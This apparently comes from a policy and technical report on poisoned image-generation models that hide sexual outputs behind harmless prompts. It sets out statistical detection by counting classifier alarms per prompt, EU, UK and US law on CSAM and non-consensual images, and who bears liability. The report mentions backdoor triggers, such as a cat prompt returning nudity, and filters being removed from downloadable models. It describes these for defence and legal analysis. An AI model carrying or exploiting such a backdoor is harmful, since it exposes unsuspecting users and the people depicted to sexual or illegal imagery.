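### Counting alarms by prompt

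The detectors above mostly try to find an unknown trigger. If the hidden picture is sexual, a defender can look for the result instead, with an image classifier and a count of its alarms for each prompt. Let n be the number of pictures from one prompt, q the share that are sexual, r the share of sexual pictures that the classifier catches, and f its false alarm rate. The expected number of alarms is:

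$$n\,[\,q\,r + (1-q)\,f\,]$$

Suppose a service generates 100 pictures of cats and its classifier has a 1% false alarm rate. With a clean model, q is 0, so the service should expect about one alarm. With a fully poisoned prompt, q is 1, and a classifier that catches 95% of sexual pictures should raise about 95 alarms.

The two cases are so far apart that the exact threshold hardly matters. If the service investigates any prompt with at least ten alarms in 100 pictures, a clean prompt has about a 1 in 13 million chance of being investigated. Even if the service tracked a million different prompts, it would probably investigate none of them by mistake.

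Even a poor classifier can be enough. The table uses the error rates that Giakoumoglou's team measured for two commercial classifiers, alongside the invented one:

| Classifier | Clean prompt | Fully poisoned prompt | Prompt that returns nudity 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1 | 95 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 0.1 | 30 | 1.6 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 20 | 25 |

OpenAI's classifier has a low catch rate, but 30 alarms in 100 pictures of cats would still be obvious. ShieldGemma would be useless here because it flagged sexual pictures less often than other pictures. The method can work with a classifier that misses many sexual pictures, as long as it flags them more often than harmless ones.

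This helps the defender when a poisoned model produces sexual pictures, but it wouldn't help if the model produced hateful memes. A classifier that doesn't recognise Pepe the Frog will flag no more of 100 pictures of the frog than of 100 pictures of cats.

A company could run the check before launch. It might generate ten pictures for each of 10,000 common prompts and investigate any prompt with three or more alarms. With a 1% false alarm rate per picture, about one clean prompt would reach three alarms by chance. A fully poisoned prompt would almost always reach three if it was on the list, and a prompt as common as "a photo of a cat" probably would be.

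**Rare prompts** are the main gap in detection. If a service had a million prompts that customers each typed three times a month, about 300 clean ones would produce two or more alarms by chance, so two alarms don't prove that a prompt triggers a backdoor. The service could group prompts by meaning, counting requests for a cat, a kitten and a sleeping tabby together. This should help, because the backdoor in the meme study responded to the idea of a cat. But if the groups are too broad, a few bad pictures could go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary pictures of animals.

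**Partial effects** are also hard to see. If a prompt returned nudity 5% of the time, the invented classifier would raise about six alarms in 100 pictures, with only a 6% chance of reaching ten. The difference would be clear with 1,000 pictures, where the service would expect 57 alarms instead of 10. A very common prompt would produce 1,000 pictures quickly. Pictures that mix a cat and a person could be even harder to detect, because if the classifier missed nearly all of them, checking more wouldn't help.

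The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, and for some prompts they aren't. Classifiers wrongly flag women more often than men, so "a woman on a beach" could set off many false alarms on a clean model. A company can allow for this by running the same prompt on another model and checking the images with the same classifier. If only the downloaded model produces a cluster of alarms, that model is worth investigating.

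Someone who runs a model on their own computer has no such records. They may generate only a few pictures from each prompt and may not use a classifier. A hub could run the check once for everyone who downloads the model, although this would take far more computing than a malware scan.

A commercial service can also lose the evidence. If it deletes prompts immediately, or replaces blocked pictures without recording why, nobody will notice that the same innocent prompt keeps triggering the safety filter. The service could detect the pattern without knowing who typed the prompt, by keeping a running count of pictures and filter alarms for each prompt or group of similar prompts.

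## What do laws and platforms require?

Laws in the EU, the US and the UK ban CSAM and, increasingly, intimate images of real people made without consent, but pictures of naked adults who don't exist are mostly lawful. Wu and colleagues' cat prompt probably returned lawful pictures of this kind, so the newest bans wouldn't apply to them. If a poisoned model returned illegal pictures, liability under most of the relevant laws would depend on what each person knew or intended. This protects a user who typed a harmless prompt, and usually the hub that hosted the model. The company that offered the model to the public has less protection, because the EU now also judges the company by its safeguards.

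### Is any sexual image illegal everywhere?

Sexual images labeled "universally unsafe" are not illegal everywhere. Some countries, including China, ban pornography, while Western countries let adults make and view most of it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to the EU's AI Act, but neither covers nude pictures in which no one is identifiable.

But the exceptions are growing. Since 6 November 2026, people in England and Wales have risked prosecution for possessing or sharing pornography that shows strangulation, suffocation or simulated incest, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026). A poisoned model could therefore produce an illegal image even if everyone shown is a fictional adult.

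Each service sets its own limits on lawful nudity. OpenAI forbids sexual images, while the hobbyists who made AbsoluteReality and Juggernaut-XL advertise them as a feature. A nude returned for a cat prompt would break OpenAI's rules but might not break those of a service built on AbsoluteReality, though it would surprise users of both equally.

Laws on sexual deepfakes of real adults vary by country. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly (Bailie, 2026), reports that several countries punish people who share them, and a smaller but growing number also punish people who make them. South Korea goes furthest, with up to seven years in prison for making one and up to three for possessing, buying, saving or watching one. In England and Wales, it is an offence to intentionally create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent or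 a reasonable belief in it. That offence took effect on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill*.

In the US, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including one made with AI. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The UK has adopted the same deadline (UK Tech News, *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online*, 2026). The EU has no fixed deadline, and *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) criticises it for acting only after the harm and for relying on victims to find the images.

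They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and reported that one in six women members appeared in or had links to deepfake pornography. This measure is broad, since only eight of the 50 members they counted had altered sexual images online at the time, while others had just an old search result or a page advertising a "nudifier" app beside their portrait. Still, the criticism applies even more strongly to a poisoned model. If a stranger's prompt for a cat returned an intimate picture of a real woman, she might never learn that there was anything to report.

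CSAM comes closest to being illegal everywhere, but countries differ on images that involve no real child. According to the British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), UK law already bans creating, possessing or distributing such images, whether or not AI made them. US federal law covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from a real child, and a separate obscenity law can cover drawings. In 2002, the US Supreme Court struck down a broader ban, partly because the images it covered involved no real victim. The EU's 2011 directive covers realistic images of children who don't exist, but lets member states exempt people who make them only for private use, provided they use no real abuse material and there is no risk of the images being spread.

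### Bans on the tools

Older laws mostly target people who make or share illegal pictures, while newer ones also target the AI systems that produce them. Two bans in the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). They cover systems that generate CSAM and systems that generate realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent.

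Neither ban is absolute. For a company that puts a system on the market, they apply in two situations:

- Producing the banned material is the system's intended purpose.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that takes no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The regulation's introductory notes give examples of safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts, classifying finished pictures and acting on reports. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The notes don't set a maximum failure rate, so "sufficiently unlikely" is open to interpretation. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella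 bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that national market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The EU's AI Office takes over in some cases, such as when one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the higher figure is the limit for large companies and the lower one for small companies. For a start-up with a turnover of €2 million, the maximum would be €140,000.

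The UK has taken a narrower approach. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the definition can cover a checkpoint. The maximum sentence is five years. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the offence also covers tools for making certain drawings and other non-photographic images. The Scottish version is limited to photographs and images that look like photographs. The offence had no start date as of late August 2026.

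The factsheet says that this offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and that it targets people who optimise models to produce CSAM. The Act contains a separate offence for tools that make intimate images of adults. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (October 2026) gives police guidance on that offence.

The EU is also revising its criminal law. Designing, adapting, possessing or sharing an AI system made for CSAM could bring up to two years in prison, according to The News' *EU to criminalise AI producing child sex abuse content*. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement in June 2026. INHOPE, an association of hotlines that take reports of such material, notes in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that the agreement still needs formal adoption, and member states must then write it into national law.

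### What would each person have to know?

Legislators did not write any of these laws with poisoned image models in mind, and no court appears to have applied any of the laws to such a model. The table shows what each rule requires a person to know or intend.

| Rule | Who it covers | Knowledge or intent | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans, supply | Companies that put a system on the market | Intended purpose, or a foreseeable result without adequate safeguards | Applies from 2 December 2026 |
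| EU bans, use | Organisations and professionals who use a system | Purpose of producing the banned material | Applies from 2 December 2026 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | People who publish intimate images | Knowing publication | In force |
| Intimate image offence (England and Wales) | People who create or request an image | Intent, without a reasonable belief in consent | In force since February 2026 |
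| CSA image-generator offence (UK) | People who make, possess or supply a tool | Possessors and suppliers can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect | No start date as of late August 2026 |

#### The poisoner

The poisoner has the clearest intent, but the EU bans may still not cover the attack. If the hidden picture shows a naked adult who doesn't exist, neither ban applies. But a model poisoned with 20 photographs of real women might reproduce one closely enough for people to recognise the woman in it. The picture would then show an identifiable person, and a ban could apply.

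Suppose the attacker deliberately chose a real person. The EU's first test is based on the system's intended purpose, which the AI Act defines partly by what the supplier states in instructions and advertising. An attacker would describe the model as an ordinary image generator, so this test might not cover them. The second test fits better because it is based partly on the system's training, and an attacker who trained the model to return a particular picture can hardly call the result unforeseeable.

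A checkpoint uploaded from a throwaway account may also fall outside the rules for two reasons. The bans cover AI systems, and a checkpoint on its own may count only as a model, which is one component of a system. The AI Act's supply rules also concern commercial activity, which can include free distribution but may not include anonymous sabotage.

Laws about pictures are also a poor fit. The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes people who publish an image, whereas the poisoner publishes weights that later produce one. In England, a prosecutor could argue that the poisoner created the picture through an innocent user. England's cyberflashing offence is closer to the harm in the cat case because it covers unwanted pictures. It applies to someone who intentionally sends another person a photograph of genitals, real or computer-made, to cause alarm, distress or humiliation. But it doesn't cover nudity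 in general, and it is doubtful whether planting a backdoor counts as sending a picture to whoever triggers it.

A poisoner will find it much harder to escape liability if the hidden image is CSAM. Under the UK offence, someone who adapts a model to produce CSAM can't use the defence of not knowing, which protects only those who possess or supply the tool. A contractor who poisoned a client's model would also be liable for breach of contract, whatever the hidden image showed.

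#### The hub

A hub that unknowingly stores a poisoned model is fairly safe from liability. The UK offence exempts an internet service that stores a user's file without knowing that it is a CSA image-generator, as long as the service promptly removes the file or blocks access to it once it finds out. Another offence in the same Act, which carries up to ten years in prison, applies to people who run an internet service only if they intend to facilitate child sexual abuse. The EU's Digital Services Act also generally protects hosts that don't know about illegal content and act quickly once they do.

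These rules make sense for a platform with millions of models, but they give hubs little reason to look for backdoors. A hub that generated pictures from common prompts, as suggested in the previous section, might find something it then had to deal with. The Digital Services Act reduces this problem by letting hosts investigate voluntarily without losing their protection. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to go further and require app stores, payment firms and hosting companies to check for such harms. Under their proposal, companies could also be liable for failing to prevent them.

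The 48-hour removal rules may not cover a checkpoint, because they apply to intimate images and a checkpoint is a file of numbers. But model hubs can act under their own rules. Hugging Face disabled PoisonGPT even though the falsehood planted in it, about the moon landing, was not illegal. A hub could presumably also remove a model that returned lawful nudity for "a photo of a cat".

#### The service

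A company that builds a public image service on a downloaded checkpoint usually counts as the system's "provider" under the AI Act, even if somebody else trained the model. Its liability would then depend largely on whether the illegal pictures were foreseeable and whether its safeguards were adequate.

A backdoor makes the illegal picture reproducible almost by definition, but it is much harder to argue that the company should have foreseen it. Researchers have warned about poisoned image models since 2023, but a company could reply that no one is confirmed to have released one that produces sexual pictures. A regulator may therefore ask whether the company took ordinary precautions. A company that relied on a prompt filter would have a weak defence, because the filter can't detect a harmless prompt that triggers a sexual picture. Its defence would be much stronger if it had classified finished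 pictures, tested common prompts and logged its filter's alarms, even if a few pictures got through.

Once several users had reported the same prompt, the company could no longer plausibly call the next sexual image unforeseeable. The ban also requires safeguards to "correct observed or reported misuse". This phrase may not cover the cat case, because the user who complains has misused nothing. But a third party's tampering could count as misuse, and the introductory notes also mention correcting the illegal output itself.

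The UK offence works differently but has a similar result. A service that supplied a model adapted to produce CSAM could defend itself by proving that it didn't know, and had no reason to suspect, what the model was. Ignored complaints would be strong evidence against it. The burden of proof is on the service, so records of its tests and complaint handling would be valuable.

#### The user

Someone who asks for a picture of a cat and receives an illegal image faces very little legal risk under the EU bans. The ban on use applies only to people who use a system in order to produce the banned material, and the notes expressly exclude accidental generation. Private users also fall outside the AI Act's definition of a "deployer", which covers only people who use a system for their work or for an organisation.

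The English offence of creating an intimate image requires intent. The Court of Appeal held in 2002 that "making" an indecent image of a child requires a deliberate act by someone who knows that the image is, or is likely to be, of that kind. A person who typed "a photo of a cat" into a poisoned model wouldn't have that knowledge.

Keeping an illegal picture after seeing it can be an offence even if receiving it was not. US federal law gives a defence to someone who has fewer than three such images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. Forwarding the picture to the company as proof could create a new legal problem. Services that want users to report these pictures therefore need a button that identifies the picture in the service's own records, so that users don't have to save or send it.

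### Does the AI Act require protection against poisoning?

The AI Act requires some providers to protect their systems against poisoning, but most image generators will never have to meet this requirement. Article 15 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to protect them against attacks. Where appropriate, they must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to tampering with the training data (data poisoning) or with pre-trained components (model poisoning). A poisoned checkpoint is a clear example of model poisoning.

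The duty in Article 15 applies to systems that the law classes as high-risk. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists systems in areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and border management. A second group is AI used in products that already have their own safety laws. An app that draws cats belongs to neither group, but Article 15 could apply to an image model that is part of a high-risk system, such as one that generates material for grading students.

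Even for those systems, the duty doesn't apply yet. The regulation that added the two bans also postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the product group. The EU said one reason was that technical standards were taking a long time to prepare. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

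Providers of high-risk systems will also need a written agreement with outside suppliers of models and other components. The agreement must specify what information and technical access the supplier will provide, which could help a client check a contractor's fine-tuning. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, so an individual who uploads a small add-on to a hub would not need an agreement with the client.

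An ordinary image service therefore has no direct duty under Article 15 to look for backdoors. The two new bans give it an indirect reason to look for them, because an undetected one could produce banned images, but this reason doesn't apply to backdoors that produce nude images of unidentifiable adults.

### Grok and the lawsuit over requested images

The largest recent dispute over sexual AI images concerns pictures that users asked for. In late December 2025, the social network X let users edit any posted picture with one click using Grok, Elon Musk's AI tool. Many used it to make people in pictures appear undressed. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added technical restrictions on such edits on 14 January.

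The best-known estimate, from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, is that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children (*Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, 2026). The group drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had made and posted to X. An AI tool classed 12,995 of these (65%) as sexualised. People reviewed the possible images of children and counted 101 in which the person was clearly under 18.

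The sample was large enough to keep the sampling error in the main figure small, at about 30,000 images either way. The figure for children is less precise because it rests on 101 pictures, and sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Errors by the AI tool could matter more, though CCDH reports an F1 score of 95% for it.

CCDH's figure of 3 million covers photorealistic pictures of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, as well as sexual poses and situations. Some of these pictures would be legal almost anywhere, so the figure is not an estimate of illegal images. CCDH didn't analyse the prompts or the original pictures, and acknowledges that it can't tell how many people had consented or how many pictures were already sexualised before the edit. For the same reason, the data can't show whether any harmless request returned a sexual picture.

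The court case also concerns deliberate misuse. Huo (2026), in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, reports that new plaintiffs have joined a US class action against SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, and Stability AI, which released versions of Stable Diffusion. They say people used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of them as children.

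The case could help settle whether an AI company owes a duty to someone who never used its product but appears in a picture made with it. It could also show how far that duty depends on the company's control over how its model is used. SpaceXAI runs Grok and can check each picture, while Stability AI has released models that other people run on their own computers, where they can remove the filters. A ruling that treated the two companies alike would worry publishers of downloadable models. The case might also address whether US law protects the companies as hosts of their users' content or treats a generated picture as partly their own work. It might settle none of these questions if the parties reach an agreement or the judge decides it on narrower grounds.

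Even a clear ruling in the lawsuit would only partly settle how the law applies to poisoned models. The lawsuit is about what the companies should have done to stop the obvious wrongdoers, the people who asked for the pictures. In the cat case, the wrongdoer is a third party whom the company may never identify. A ruling that companies must guard against foreseeable misuse would help a victim, but she would still have to persuade the court that the company should have foreseen sabotage.

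### How can anyone test a safeguard against CSAM?

A company can test a nudity filter by generating nude pictures and counting how many the filter misses. Generating CSAM is a crime in many places, whatever the reason, so developers may have no lawful way to find out whether their safeguards against it work.

Suppose a company receives complaints that a harmless prompt returns what looks like CSAM. If the images showed adult nudity, it could run the prompt 100 times to see how often this happens. Doing that with suspected CSAM would mean generating images it knew were likely to be illegal, so it couldn't claim, as the first user could, that the result was an accident. The safer response would be to block the prompt, take the model out of service and contact the authorities. This protects users, but the company might never learn how often the backdoor worked.

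In the UK, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the government to create a "technology testing defence" for organisations it authorises. Greenberg reports in *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery* that the plan is to let child-safety charities and technology firms examine AI tools before release. Kerry Smith, chief executive of the Internet Watch Foundation, said it "could be a vital step". The defence also covers non-consensual intimate images and extreme pornography, according to Hanson (2025) in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, so an authorised organisation could test safeguards against these as well as child sexual abuse imagery.

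Testing a model can itself produce illegal images. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025), an expert group is to help protect sensitive data, prevent illegal images from leaking and support the researchers, who may find the work distressing. The legal defence for such testing requires permission, so an independent researcher who downloads a suspicious checkpoint can't run the test and rely on good intentions.

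The EU's new ban on systems that generate CSAM exempts legitimate testing of whether a system complies with the ban, but only where national law already recognises a defence for acting with a legal right. A team working in several EU countries could therefore need separate legal advice in each.

The main US federal offences have no defence for safety testing. The defence for someone who promptly reports or destroys fewer than three images doesn't suit a test, because a test would deliberately generate many. US developers could use a scheme like the British one, with advance permission and strict storage rules, but it would need to protect them from state as well as federal prosecution.

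Even authorised testers could miss a backdoor if they only asked for forbidden pictures and never tried ordinary prompts.
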